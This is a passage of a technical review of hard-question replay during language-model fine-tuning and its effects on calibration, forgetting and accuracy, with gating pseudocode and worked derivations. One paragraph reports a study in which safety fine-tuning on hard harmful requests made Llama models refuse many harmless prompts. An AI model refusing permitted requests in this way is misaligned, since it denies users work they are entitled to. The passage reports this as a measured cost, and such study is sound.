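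Thede and colleagues also recorded the batches that a 4-billion-parameter model selected and trained the 9-billion one on them, with similar results to running the method directly on the larger model. Calibration may not transfer between model sizes in this way, which would make a small model unreliable for timing hard-question replay on a larger one. Li and Wagle also trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model on the data that made their 4-billion one more overconfident, and its ECE fell from 0.278 to 0.204. A replay schedule based on the smaller model's calibration would have missed the larger one's decay.

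### Expanding intervals in MSSR

Lu, He and colleagues (2026), in *MSSR*, took their replay timing from research on human memory, where reviews work best at growing intervals. Each interval is longer than the last by a shrinking proportion:

$$\Delta_{k+1} = \Delta_k\,(1 + \eta\, e^{-\rho k}).$$

Replay becomes less frequent over time, following a sequence such as 1, 2, 4, 7, 15, and the replay share decays towards a minimum. A separate component favours examples that the model has probably forgotten, judging by their loss and the time since their last review.

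Three models were fine-tuned on general instructions, then school mathematics, then competition mathematics. The table gives average accuracy in percent on a general-knowledge test and two mathematics tests.

| Replay timing | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No replay | 48.5 | 52.5 | 52.1 |
| Fixed | 49.2 | 53.0 | 52.8 |
| When the loss becomes unstable | 49.3 | 53.2 | 53.7 |
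| When accuracy on earlier tasks drops | 49.9 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| MSSR timing only | 49.6 | 53.2 | 54.0 |
| MSSR timing and selection | 50.8 | 54.4 | 54.5 |

The paper reports an average of 54.3 for MSSR timing on Qwen, but the three underlying scores average 54.0. The timing alone beat fixed replay by 0.2 to 1.2 points. It scored within 0.3 points of the two triggered schedules, a difference that could easily be noise. Adding the selection component helped more on two of the three models. The full method took 5% longer to run than fixed replay, whereas the accuracy trigger needed frequent evaluations.

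Lu and colleagues also compared interval patterns. In one table, accuracy rises from 76.1% with fixed intervals to 78.5% with their pattern, and forgetting falls from 4.8% to 2.4%. In another table of the same comparison, forgetting rises from 0.0 to 4.5. Those figures exactly match each pattern's accuracy gain over fixed intervals, so the forgetting column is probably mislabelled.

All these experiments measure accuracy and retention of earlier tasks, not calibration. The timing may even be the opposite of what is needed to counteract calibration decay, since MSSR reduces replay as training goes on, when overconfidence usually builds up.

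### Why accuracy and loss are poor triggers

Calibration can worsen while accuracy stays level or improves, as it did in Xie and colleagues' runs. *Continual Calibration* reports a more extreme case. After a model was trained on one unrelated task, its accuracy on a sentence-comparison task changed by two points, but the share of its prediction sets that contained the right answer fell from 87% to 34%. If replay had been set to start after a three-point drop in accuracy, it would not have started.

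Loss is sensitive to confidence, but it mixes two quantities. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, start from a standard decomposition of the expected loss:

$$\text{loss} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,[d(p, c)]}_{\text{calibration error}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,[e(c)]}_{\text{refinement error}}.$$

Here $p$ is the model's prediction, $c$ is the true frequency of each answer among questions with that prediction, $d$ is the distance between them, and $e(c)$ is the uncertainty that would remain if $c$ replaced $p$. Refinement error is low when the predictions separate the possible answers well, so it is closely related to discrimination.

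Total loss can fall while calibration gets worse. For example, at one checkpoint a model answers every two-option question with 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time, for a loss of 0.611. Later it gives half its answers with 97% confidence and gets 90% of them right, and gives the rest with 70% confidence and gets 60% right. The model is now overconfident in both halves, but the loss has fallen to 0.537 because a 0.112 drop in refinement error outweighs a rise in calibration error from zero to 0.038. If replay started only when the loss rose, it would not start here.

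For an image classifier, Berta and colleagues found that the two errors reached their lowest points at different epochs, and that some calibration error remained where the total was lowest. This qualifies the argument in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that stopping near the lowest held-out loss keeps language models calibrated. Stopping there may keep them close to calibrated, but a simple adjustment of confidence might still lower the loss. Berta and colleagues measure this difference by fitting a temperature after each epoch and recording how much it lowers the loss. A trainer could also use that reduction to trigger replay, provided the fitted temperature is above 1, since a value below 1 means the model is underconfident.

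If the finished model will be asked unfamiliar questions, the held-out set used to decide when replay starts and stops needs to include some. During Li and Wagle's long run, which used no hard-question replay, the loss on held-out examples from one of the training sources fell from 0.65 to 0.001 while calibration on the outside benchmark got worse.

### A gate on confidence minus accuracy

The natural signal is the gap between mean confidence and accuracy on a fixed set of $n$ held-out questions:

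$$g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (C_i - z_i),$$

where $C_i$ is the confidence in answer $i$ and $z_i$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise. Unlike ECE, the gap has a sign. Oversampling is meant to lower confidence, so replay should start only when the gap is positive. With 2,000 questions and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error of the gap is about 0.009.

The gate below is a proposal, and its settings are starting points for a trial. It starts replay when the gap exceeds 0.05 and stops it when the gap falls below 0.02. With a single threshold, small fluctuations would keep switching replay on and off. The minimum duration also guards against noise. *Confident in a Confidence Score*, which found large swings between epochs, similarly recommends tuning how long to wait and how much change to tolerate in early stopping.

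```
open_at, close_at = 0.05, 0.02
min_intervals = 2                  # shortest period of replay
max_share, gain = 0.20, 3

replay = False
intervals = 0
last_gap = gap before fine-tuning

at each checkpoint:
    gap = mean confidence - accuracy     # on the gating set

    if replay:
        intervals = intervals + 1
        if gap < 0 or (gap < close_at and intervals >= min_intervals):
            replay = False
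    else if gap > open_at and gap > last_gap:
        replay = True
        intervals = 0

    share = min(max_share, gain * gap) if replay else 0
    last_gap = gap
    train to the next checkpoint with this replay share
```

The condition `gap > last_gap` keeps the gate shut while ordinary training is already reducing overconfidence, as it did in the news-comment model that Schwager and colleagues fine-tuned. If the gap turns negative, the gate closes at once, even if the minimum duration has not passed. The cap on copies of each question still applies, so the actual share may be lower than the gate allows.

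Here is a trace with illustrative numbers:

| Checkpoint | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Gate | Replay share until next checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.780 | 0.77 | 0.010 | closed | 0 |
| 2 | 0.830 | 0.79 | 0.040 | closed | 0 |
| 3 | 0.880 | 0.80 | 0.080 | opens | 20% |
| 4 | 0.815 | 0.80 | 0.015 | open | 4.5% |
| 5 | 0.840 | 0.80 | 0.040 | open | 12% |
| 6 | 0.820 | 0.81 | 0.010 | closes | 0 |

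At checkpoint 3, the formula gives a replay share of 24%, which the maximum reduces to 20%. At checkpoint 4, the gap is below the closing threshold, but replay has lasted only one interval, so it continues at a low share. The gap is the same at checkpoints 2 and 5, but the gate stays closed at checkpoint 2 and open at checkpoint 5 because the thresholds for opening and closing differ.

Overconfidence on some answers can cancel underconfidence on others in the average gap between confidence and accuracy. If half the answers have 90% confidence and 80% accuracy, and the other half have 50% confidence and 60% accuracy, the average gap is zero but the ECE is 0.10. The trainer should therefore also plot the gap for each confidence bin.

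A more serious difficulty is that overconfidence on held-out questions often appears because the model has begun to memorise its training questions. By the time the gate opens, repeating those questions may have little effect, or could even make the problem worse, as Uzunoglu and colleagues' results on extra epochs suggest. The gap would then stay high and the gate would hold replay at its maximum. One safeguard is to stop replay permanently if the gap hasn't fallen after three checkpoints. Another is to set aside some hard questions at the start and use them only when the gate opens, so that the extra training uses questions the model hasn't seen. Nobody appears to have tested this second safeguard, and if the gate never opens, the model never trains on those questions.

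### Separate questions for the final test

The gating set can't double as the final test set, because replay continues until the calibration gap measured on those questions is small. Replay tends to stop when the measured gap happens to be below the true one, so the measurement at that point is biased downwards.

Tuning the thresholds adds more bias. Suppose a trainer tries 20 gate settings, each with a true gap of 0.03 and an independent measurement error of 0.009. The smallest measured gap will be about 0.013 on average, less than half the true value. Real runs tested on the same questions would have correlated errors, which would reduce this bias but not remove it.

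The final comparison therefore needs questions that were not used to open the replay gate, set its thresholds or choose a checkpoint. Even reading a model's mistakes on a test set can compromise it. Li and Wagle kept their 231 benchmark questions out of training, tuning and checkpoint selection, but they used errors on those questions to decide what training data to add next, so they call their fine-tuning results exploratory. The acceptance checks in *Operon-S1* also use separate questions, but those checks are for deciding whether to release a finished version, not when to replay.

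### AdaFocal

An earlier method already uses calibration on validation data to change the emphasis on hard examples, though through the loss instead of sampling. Ghosh, Schaaf and Gormley (2022), in *AdaFocal*, build on focal loss,

$$-(1-p)^{\gamma} \log p,$$

where $p$ is the probability of the correct answer. At $\gamma = 0$ this is cross-entropy. At $\gamma = 3$, an example with $p = 0.9$ has a weight of 0.001 and one with $p = 0.3$ has a weight of 0.343. Focal loss therefore nearly stops pushing up answers that are already probable, whereas oversampling at a 20% replay share reduces that push by only about a fifth.

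After each epoch, AdaFocal sorts the validation answers into 15 bins by confidence and updates a separate $\gamma$ for each bin $b$:

$$\gamma_b \leftarrow \gamma_b \exp\bigl(\text{conf}_b - \text{acc}_b\bigr).$$

Each training example uses the $\gamma$ of the bin that its $p$ falls into. A bin's $\gamma$ rises, up to a limit of 20, when the bin is overconfident and falls when it is underconfident. Once $\gamma$ drops below 0.2, the bin switches to inverse focal loss, $-(1+p)^{|\gamma|} \log p$, which raises confidence by giving confident examples more weight. A bin can also switch back to focal loss.

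| Model and task | ECE, cross-entropy | ECE, preset focal loss | ECE, AdaFocal | Test error, cross-entropy → AdaFocal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 images | 0.172 | 0.056 | 0.014 | 23.3% → 22.6% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet images | 0.029 | 0.168 | 0.019 | 27.1% → 27.1% |
| BERT, newsgroup posts | 0.085 | 0.086 | 0.040 | 16.1% → 17.2% |

The preset version uses $\gamma = 5$ when $p$ is below 0.2 and $\gamma = 3$ otherwise. It made the model badly underconfident on ImageNet, because cross-entropy had not produced an overconfident model there. AdaFocal switched nearly all the bins to inverse focal loss on ImageNet. These results are good evidence, from a related loss, for measuring calibration before emphasising hard examples. AdaFocal was less impressive on text, where it raised BERT's error by about a point, while temperature scaling brought the ordinary model's ECE down to 0.045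 without changing its answers.

Ghosh and colleagues first set $\gamma$ directly from the current gap. As the gap closed, $\gamma$ returned to 1 and the correction weakened, so they instead computed each new $\gamma$ from its previous value. The gate proposed above has the same weakness, because its replay share shrinks with the gap. It may therefore keep overconfidence moderate without eliminating it. Keeping the share constant until the gate closes would avoid this, but would be more likely to overshoot.

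AdaFocal's updates are also slow for fine-tuning. With a steady gap of 0.10, three updates raise $\gamma$ only from 1 to 1.35. A three-epoch run would need larger steps or several updates per epoch.

### When a gate discards useful signal

Pershin, Golovanov and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Gated LLM Pseudo-Observations for Online Contextual Bandits*, tested a gate in a very different setting. A contextual bandit is a program that repeatedly chooses among options and sees the reward only for the one it picks. Here it recommended one of five news articles to each reader. A language model estimated the chance of a click on the articles the program hadn't shown, and the program learned from these estimates with weight

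$$w = w_0\, e^{-\eta E},$$

where $E$ is a running average of the squared error of the language model's estimates for the articles shown. Over 100 rounds, the program without a language model lost 32 clicks compared with perfect choices. With a constant weight of 0.1 it lost 26, and with the gate ($w_0 = 0.3$, $\eta = 10$) it lost 33, so the whole benefit disappeared.

Pershin and colleagues conclude that the gate was too aggressive. The estimates were useful and their errors were small, between 0.05 and 0.08, yet the gate cut their weight. At $\eta = 10$, an error of 0.06 removes 45% of the weight, while at $\eta = 2$ it would remove 11%. But they also state that the weight fell below 0.02, whereas their formula gives 0.13 to 0.18 for the errors they report, which is more than the constant weight that worked better. Each result comes from a single random seed, so the gate's poor performance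 could also be due to chance.

Readers clicked an article in only about 38% of rounds, which amounts to roughly 8% of the articles. Always predicting 8% would give a squared error of about 0.07, similar to what Pershin and colleagues measured, so the error signal can't show whether the estimates rank the articles usefully.

The experiment did not train the language model. Its gate decided how far another program should trust the model's estimates, and a larger error reduced their weight, whereas in the replay gate a larger gap increases the share of replayed questions. Still, both gates need settings that match the usual size of their signal. If a model's gap settles at 0.045, a gate that opens at 0.05 never starts replay, however long the overconfidence lasts. A pilot run without replay would show how large the gap usually gets, and the trainer could set the thresholds from that.

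## What experiments show about emphasising hard questions

A limited search found no experiment that repeats wrongly answered questions throughout a long fine-tuning run and compares the resulting calibration with that of an equally long ordinary run. Among the closest experiments, some select training examples by the model's errors but report no calibration figures for the control. Others measure calibration carefully but emphasise something other than wrongly answered questions.

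### Long training without replay

Li and Wagle fine-tuned one 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.5-4B, on the training set that made it more overconfident and on five others, but they did not test hard-question replay or a gate. About half of the first set, which they call the intent data, consists of customer and voice-assistant requests that the model must match to one of up to 151 purposes. The rest is common-sense questions.

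| Training data | Steps | JevBench accuracy | JevBench ECE | Accuracy, other benchmarks | ECE, other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 81.4% | 0.057 | 78.6% | 0.058 |
| Intent, 3,000 examples | 100 | 77.5% | 0.092 | 78.3% | 0.085 |
| Intent, 95,461 examples | 2,984 | 74.9% | 0.134 | 77.4% | 0.101 |
| Reasoning and intent, 9,000 | 282 | 81.4% | 0.067 | 78.7% | 0.067 |
| Reasoning and intent, 21,000 | 657 | 78.8% | 0.094 | 79.3% | 0.089 |
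| Reasoning and intent, 30,000 | 938 | 77.1% | 0.094 | 78.8% | 0.076 |
| The 9,000 plus long documents | 375 | 80.1% | 0.070 | 78.9% | 0.087 |

JevBench is the outside benchmark mentioned earlier. The other benchmarks include tests of knowledge and reasoning such as MMLU and ARC-Challenge, and their accuracy is an average over six of them, with 4,000 questions in all. Every run made at most one pass over its data, with batches of about 32 and a learning rate that peaked at 2 × 10⁻⁶ and then fell. Each row is a separate run with a single seed, so the rows don't show one model at different stages of training. JevBench has 231 questions, so the standard error of its accuracy is about 2.6 percentage points, and small differences in its ECE mean little.

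The full intent run has the highest ECE on both sets of benchmarks. On JevBench, its accuracy fell by 6.5 points and its ECE rose by 7.7, so much of the miscalibration there could come from lost accuracy. On the other benchmarks, its accuracy fell by only 1.2 points while its ECE rose by 4.3, which is a clearer case of confidence exceeding accuracy.

Roughly half of that rise in ECE had already appeared in the 100-step run, after about 3% of the training. Li and Wagle's error analysis suggests that one reason is the lack of yes/no questions in the intent data, because models trained on those data answered "yes" too often. "Yes" is the right answer to 35 of JevBench's 74 yes/no questions. The original model answered "yes" to 36 of them, the 100-step model to 55 and the full-run model to 49. The full run also lowered the average probability of options such as "none of these" from 0.056 to 0.010.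 Such an option was the right answer in only 250 of the 95,461 training examples.

Replaying hard questions couldn't have directly corrected the first of these errors, because the training set had no yes/no questions. It might have helped slightly with the second, but even if the model had got all 250 of those examples wrong and each had appeared 3.5 times as often, they would have made up less than 1% of training.

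Li and Wagle instead added new kinds of data. Their 9,000-example mix includes true/false/unknown questions and two-option questions. They also oversampled reading questions whose right answer was "none of the above", to 16% of that dataset, which comes close to repeating weak topics. ECE was lower after 282 steps on the new mix than after 100 steps on the intent data, on both sets of benchmarks. But almost everything about the data changed at once, so the comparison supports fixing gaps in the training mix but doesn't isolate the effect of repetition.

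Tripling the number of examples from each reasoning dataset raised ECE again, from 0.067 to 0.094 on JevBench and from 0.067 to 0.089 on the other benchmarks. This is consistent with longer training eroding calibration, but the share of intent questions fell at the same time, which may also have raised ECE. On the other benchmarks, the even longer 30,000-example run also had a lower ECE than the 21,000-example run.

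All these runs also penalised moving away from the original model. The penalty covers the total probability of the valid options, the ranking of invalid tokens, and the text around the answer. It does not constrain how probability is divided among the valid options, which determines the model's confidence. The decay in the full run is therefore not evidence against anchoring confidence itself, which EUA-Cal does.

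Among the open models that Li and Wagle survey, Plumb-4B comes closer to the proposal. It was fine-tuned in five rounds on a mixture of questions written by a larger model, mined errors, long documents and replayed public data. It scored 89.6% on the public JevBench questions, against 85.3% for JevK5, the model it started from. On 308 unreleased questions, where guessing would score about 29%, it scored 38.0% against JevK5's 33.1%. The survey reports no version of Plumb-4B trained without the mined errors and no calibration figures, so we can't tell whether hard examples caused the gain or how the training affected the model's confidence. JevK5 was trained on equal amounts of new questions and replayed public data, but the survey doesn't suggest that errors determined which data was replayed.

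### Training on rows a parent model got wrong

Hou and colleagues' biology controller is the closest controlled comparison, because its control trained on the same number of randomly chosen questions. When the answer options were reordered in a test of 750 questions, the version trained on selected questions changed about 42 answers (6%) and the control about 85 (11%). The public checkpoint, before this training, changed 37%. Most of the gain in stability therefore came from training on this kind of data, and selecting the questions roughly halved the remaining changes.

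Stability has some bearing on calibration. If a model gives two different answers to a question with one right answer, at least one of them is wrong. The control's change rate of 11.3% therefore means an average error rate of at least 5.7% over the two orders, and the selected version's 5.6% means at least 2.8%. But a calibrated model can change its answers as long as it gives them low confidence, and Hou and colleagues don't report confidence on the changed answers.

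Li and Wagle's results show that calibration and consistency across option orderings don't always change together. After the full intent run, their model chose the same option under every ordering for 90.5% of a set of image questions, up from 87.6%. Its ECE on those questions stayed at 0.014, while its ECE on the text benchmarks rose sharply. Shuffling the options during ordinary training was probably enough to make the model more consistent.

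The controller's runs were also short. The first round had about 117 updates, compared with 2,984 in Li and Wagle's full run, so the kind of calibration decay the proposal addresses may not have had time to develop.

A later round chose its training mix based on the errors several controllers had made. Decision types with more errors received more new rows, so the round emphasised weak topics rather than individual questions. On a test of one decision type, taken from real use of the agent, ECE fell from 0.449 to 0.015. Every example in that test had the same label and the new version got them all right, so an ECE of 0.015 means only that its average confidence was about 0.985. On a more varied test, classifying errors in failed commands, accuracy rose from 17.4% to 40.8%, but Hou and colleagues give no ECE for the new version.

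This later round also used replay for 200 of its 1,200 training rows (17%). The control received the same 200 rows, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of replay.

### Balancing confidence targets

Among resampling experiments on language models, the most closely related one that examines calibration studies confidence stated in words. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, start by observing that reasoning models nearly always state high confidence. They sampled ten responses per question from three models on mathematics problems, and fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 0.5, even though many were wrong.

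Reinforcement learning has trouble changing this habit because it learns only from the responses a model actually produces. Suppose a model can state one of several confidence values, and let $\pi_i$ be the probability that it states value $c_i$. If $u_i$ is the expected reward for stating $c_i$ and $J$ is the average reward, the gradient on that value's logit is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J).$$

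Training makes only a small update towards a confidence value that the model rarely outputs, however good that value would be. For example, suppose the model answers certain questions correctly 30% of the time, and the penalty is the squared error of its confidence. If it outputs 0.95 in 98% of responses and 0.3 in the other 2%, the gradient towards 0.3 is about 0.008. If it output each value half the time, the gradient would be about 0.106, nearly thirteen times as large.

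In the experiments, a reward of this kind lowered the ECE of Qwen3-8B but didn't improve its AUROC. After training, the model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics benchmark than on an easier one, while its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

The proposed remedy, CalibSFT, adds a stage of supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. For each question it samples 50 responses from the original model and computes the success rate $q$. Each response then receives the confidence target

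$$c^* = \tfrac12\, q + \tfrac12\, z,$$

where $z$ is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. With $q = 0.8$, a correct response gets 0.9 and a wrong one 0.4. Their average, weighted by how often each occurs, is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.8, so the targets are calibrated before any resampling.

The model always answers many questions correctly and many others incorrectly, so 61% of the targets are exactly 0 or 1. CalibSFT therefore draws an equal number of responses for each target value. This changes the natural frequencies of the targets, but Wang, Luo and colleagues report that calibration stayed comparable and the model used a wider range of confidence values.

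That result is mildly reassuring about resampling, but a short derivation shows why it could have been worse. With 50 responses per question, every target between 0 and 1 identifies both the success rate and whether the response was correct. For example, a target of 0.9 can only come from a correct response at $q = 0.8$, and 0.4 can only come from a wrong response at the same success rate. If the pool contains every target value, drawing each value equally often makes half of the responses at each success rate correct.

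| Success rate | Target if correct | Target if wrong | Average target, natural sampling | Average target, balanced sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.65 |

A model that can detect a question's difficulty, but not whether its own answer is right, would learn the values in the last column, making it overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. At $q = 0.8$, balancing raises the ratio of wrong to correct responses fourfold, the same change that turned 0.8 into 0.5 in the earlier 80/20 example. The shift is smaller here because half of each target comes from the success rate. At $q = 0.2$, balancing raises the share of correct responses instead, which is the opposite of what hard-question oversampling does.

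If calibration still stayed good, the model may have been able to tell many of its right answers from its wrong ones, and then the mix matters much less. The later reinforcement learning could also correct a distortion, since it scores the model on its own unbalanced responses.

Starting from a model trained with CalibSFT improved both calibration and discrimination for five reinforcement-learning methods on 16 benchmarks, with similar accuracy. These gains come from the whole method, which changes the targets as well as the sampling. CalibSFT also trains the model on the confidence statements in wrong responses, but not on the reasoning in them. The hard-question proposal has no such precaution because it trains only on correct answers.

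### Focal loss and its inverse

Focal loss emphasises hard examples more strongly than any realistic amount of oversampling. It multiplies cross-entropy by $(1-p)^{\gamma}$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. It was first used in object detection, where easy background regions vastly outnumber the objects of interest. In *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020) proposed it as a remedy for overconfidence and reported that networks trained with it were well calibrated even before temperature scaling. In *Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks*, Wang, Feng and Zhang (2021) argued for the opposite weighting, now called inverse focal loss, which multiplies cross-entropy by $(1+p)^{\gamma}$.

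At $\gamma = 2$, the two factors and the resulting pushes on the correct answer's logit are as follows. The push also depends on how the factor changes with $p$, so it isn't just the factor times the cross-entropy push.

| Loss | Factor at $p=0.2$ | Factor at $p=0.9$ | Push at $p=0.2$ | Push at $p=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.100 |
| Focal | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.92 | 0.003 |
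| Inverse focal | 1.44 | 3.61 | 0.53 | 0.325 |

With cross-entropy, the gradient from the hard example is eight times as large as the gradient from the easy one. Focal loss raises that ratio to about 320, and inverse focal loss lowers it to 1.6.

Focal loss and inverse focal loss can both improve calibration, partly because they correct different initial errors, which is why AdaFocal switches between them. In the AdaFocal experiments, a preset focal loss helped on one image dataset and hurt on another. It used the schedule of Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues.

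Which loss gives the lower ECE can also depend on whether researchers measure it before or after temperature scaling. Wang, Feng and Zhang found that training methods which discourage confident predictions often give better probabilities at first but leave less for temperature scaling to improve. A network trained to be more confident could therefore look worse than one trained with such a method at the end of training, but better after rescaling.

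The next table shows the contrast more sharply, using ideal probabilities derived for questions the model can't tell apart, with two options and $\gamma = 2$ for both losses. The last column covers a form of oversampling in which the trainer draws each question in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the current model's probability, and trains with ordinary cross-entropy.

| Share with answer A | Cross-entropy | Focal | Inverse focal | Sampling by $1-p$ |
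|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.81 |

Focal loss makes a calibrated model underconfident and inverse focal loss makes it overconfident, but neither changes its answer. Focal loss divides the log-odds by about 2.7 in all three rows, so temperature scaling can almost exactly undo the underconfidence. Multiplying the logits by 2.7 turns 0.63 back into 0.80 and 0.75 back into 0.95. Inverse focal loss adds roughly 1.5 to the log-odds of the favoured answer, and no single temperature can remove that shift.

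Wang, Feng and Zhang found that focal loss was the harder of the two to repair in real networks, although the evidence above suggests it should be the easier. This is probably because their networks could memorise the training data, whereas the derivation assumes they can't. Once a network has learned an example, focal loss does little to raise its confidence further. In the simplified setting used earlier for cross-entropy, raising confidence from 0.9 to 0.99 takes over a thousand times as long with focal loss. Very easy examples may then end up with much the same confidence as those the network only just gets right, and rescaling can't restore the distinction. This explanation is plausible but goes beyond the derivation.

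### Graded sampling instead of a fixed multiplier

The last column of that table matters more for the proposal than focal loss itself. Suppose the trainer draws questions in proportion to $(1-p)^\gamma$ and keeps the scores up to date. For a group with a share $a$ of A answers, the pushes on A's logit balance when

$$a\,(1-p)^{\gamma+1} = (1-a)\,p^{\gamma+1}.$$

Taking logarithms gives

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{1}{\gamma+1}\,\log\frac{a}{1-a}.$$

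Sampling by $1-p$ therefore halves the log-odds, as a temperature of 2 would, whereas a fixed multiplier $r$ subtracts $\log r$ from the log-odds of every group. In the earlier example of a model whose log-odds double on held-out questions, no single $r$ worked for all three groups, but sampling by $1-p$ would, giving held-out confidences of 0.60, 0.80 and 0.95.

Old scores can make the weighting overshoot. If the trainer calculates the weights once, from a calibrated parent with a confidence of 0.8 in A, the B questions keep a weight of 0.8 and the A questions 0.2. The learned probability of A is then 0.5, instead of the 0.67 it would be with scores updated during training. Updating the scores avoids the overshoot because the weight of the B questions falls as the model becomes less sure of A.

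Caps on extra copies also limit the correction. Halving the log-odds requires drawing B questions more than four times as often as A questions in the group with 95% A answers, and about ten times as often with 99% A answers. A cap of two extra copies allows about 3.5 times, so the most confident groups would stay somewhat overconfident. Wrong labels are also most likely to be mistaken for hard questions in these groups, so simply raising the cap isn't a good solution.

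No experiment appears to have tried this on a language model. The algebra assumes two answer options, questions the model can't tell apart, and enough training between updates to the question weights. Memorisation would weaken the effect, as it does for every form of reweighting. Even so, the algebra suggests that an experiment on hard-question replay should compare graded, frequently updated weights with a simple rule based only on whether the model answered correctly, since the two could distort confidence quite differently.

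### How close each result comes

The table orders the evidence by how closely the intervention resembles repeating wrongly answered questions during fine-tuning.

| Evidence | What it emphasises | Comparison | Effect on calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | questions the parent got wrong or found unlikely | random questions, same number | unknown, no ECE for the control |
| *Just Train Twice* | misclassified images, repeated | no repetition, and different schedules | not measured |
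| Plumb-4B | mined errors, among other new data | its starting model | not reported |
| Li and Wagle's reasoning mix | kinds of question an earlier run handled badly | different data and run length | lower ECE than the intent runs |
| CogCalib's training-mix experiments | questions unknown to the model | sets of equal size | lower ECE with more unknown questions |
| Wang and colleagues' CalibSFT | less common confidence targets | unbalanced sampling | about the same |
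| Focal loss and AdaFocal | low-probability answers, through the loss | cross-entropy | better or worse, depending on the initial error |
| Class resampling in tree ensembles | examples of the rare class | original data | slightly worse when rare examples are repeated |

The experiments most similar to oversampling hard questions generally provide the weakest evidence about calibration. Those in the first three rows use the model's errors to choose what to train on, but none reports a calibration result with a matching control. The best-controlled calibration evidence for language models comes from the CogCalib experiment, which did not repeat hard questions more often than others. Focal loss has been tested in the most experiments, but mostly on images.

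These results make it plausible that putting more weight on hard material can lower a model's confidence, but they don't measure how much replaying hard questions would lower it over a long training run. They also give a reason to expect harm when a model is already calibrated, because focal loss harmed such a model on ImageNet.

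## Costs in accuracy, forgetting and stability

Even when replaying hard questions lowers a model's overconfidence, it may also cause the model to get fewer ordinary questions right, lose abilities it had before fine-tuning, memorise the repeated questions, or vary more between checkpoints and random seeds. No experiment appears to have measured these costs for hard-question replay over a long training run, so this section relies on evidence from related kinds of training and on derivations.

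### Accuracy on ordinary questions

With a fixed number of steps, a replay share of 25% removes a quarter of the ordinary draws, and what the model learns from hard questions may not make up for losing them. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) reports that training only on hard or only on easy questions fails to carry over to other difficulty levels, although some earlier studies it reviews found good transfer. *Data Difficulty and the Generalization--Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) measures the difficulty of mathematics questions by the length of the worked solution. It reports that the gain from fine-tuning rose with difficulty up to a middle level and then fell, and that the gain also depended on the base model and the amount of data. These experiments used one difficulty range at a time. At a 25% replay share, ordinary questions still fill most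 of each batch, so the loss of accuracy should be smaller.

Training only on harmful requests can do much more damage. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) trained two Llama models on harmful requests that sometimes got past the models' safeguards, paired with safe responses. After training on the hardest half of these requests, the 8-billion-parameter model refused 80% to 84% of harmless prompts that resembled attacks, up from 20% to 22%, and 32% of plainly harmless prompts, up from 4.5%. A random half of the requests did nearly as much damage, so the lack of balance mattered more than the difficulty. Alternating the hard requests with harmless lookalikes lowered the two refusal rates to about 50% and 14%. Each result comes from a single seed.

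A set of hard questions can be one-sided, for instance if most of the right answers are "no". The other questions in each batch should then include some that resemble the hard ones but have different answers.

Overall accuracy can hide this cost. Suppose the original model answered 80% of the held-out questions correctly. If accuracy on those falls from 95% to 93% while accuracy on the rest rises from 30% to 38%, overall accuracy stays at 82%. The trainer should report the two groups separately and compare them with an equally long run without replay. Comparing only with the original model would be misleading, because some of its correct answers were lucky and would be lost in any run. If replay caused the drop, the simplest change is to lower its share. Keeping all the ordinary draws and adding replays to them also works, but takes a third more steps if replays make up 25% of the total.

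### How correcting one answer damages another

Jin and Ren (2024), in *What Will My Model Forget?*, studied forgetting at the level of single examples. They fine-tuned two older language models, BART0 and FLAN-T5, on questions the models had answered wrongly, one question at a time. They then checked 3,600 examples from the models' earlier training for forgetting.

In one case, they corrected FLAN-T5's answer to a question about research methods. The model then stopped recognising that "How can you lose weight quickly?" and "How do I lose weight in a short time?" mean the same thing. The correction had lowered the logits of the words "not" and "duplicates" by 3.4 and 3.8. This made no difference to the research question, where both words had probabilities near zero. But a small part of the change carried over to the other example:

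| Logit on the weight-loss example | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| "duplicates" (correct) | −2.23 | −2.63 |
| "not" | −2.30 | −2.56 |

The correct answer went from leading by 0.07 to trailing by 0.07. Answers with narrow leads are easily lost this way, even when the two questions have no obvious connection.

Jin and Ren also corrected many errors in sequence and measured the percentage drop in correct answers on the earlier examples. All the replay in this table uses earlier training examples, not the errors.

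| Replay during correction | BART0 | FLAN-T5, 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.3% | 4.4% |
| Random earlier examples | 5.8% | 1.9% |
| Earlier examples predicted to be forgotten | 1.6% | 0.1% |

More than 95% of the corrections worked immediately, but by the end of the sequence FLAN-T5 gave the corrected answer in only 67% to 85% of cases. Jin and Ren trained for up to 30 steps on each error when updating more than the output layer, which is harsher than mixing errors into ordinary batches. In a follow-up, *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations* (2024), they found that a few simple patterns explain much of the variation in which examples a model forgets when it learns a new task. As before, giving more weight in replay to the examples they predicted the model would forget reduced forgetting.

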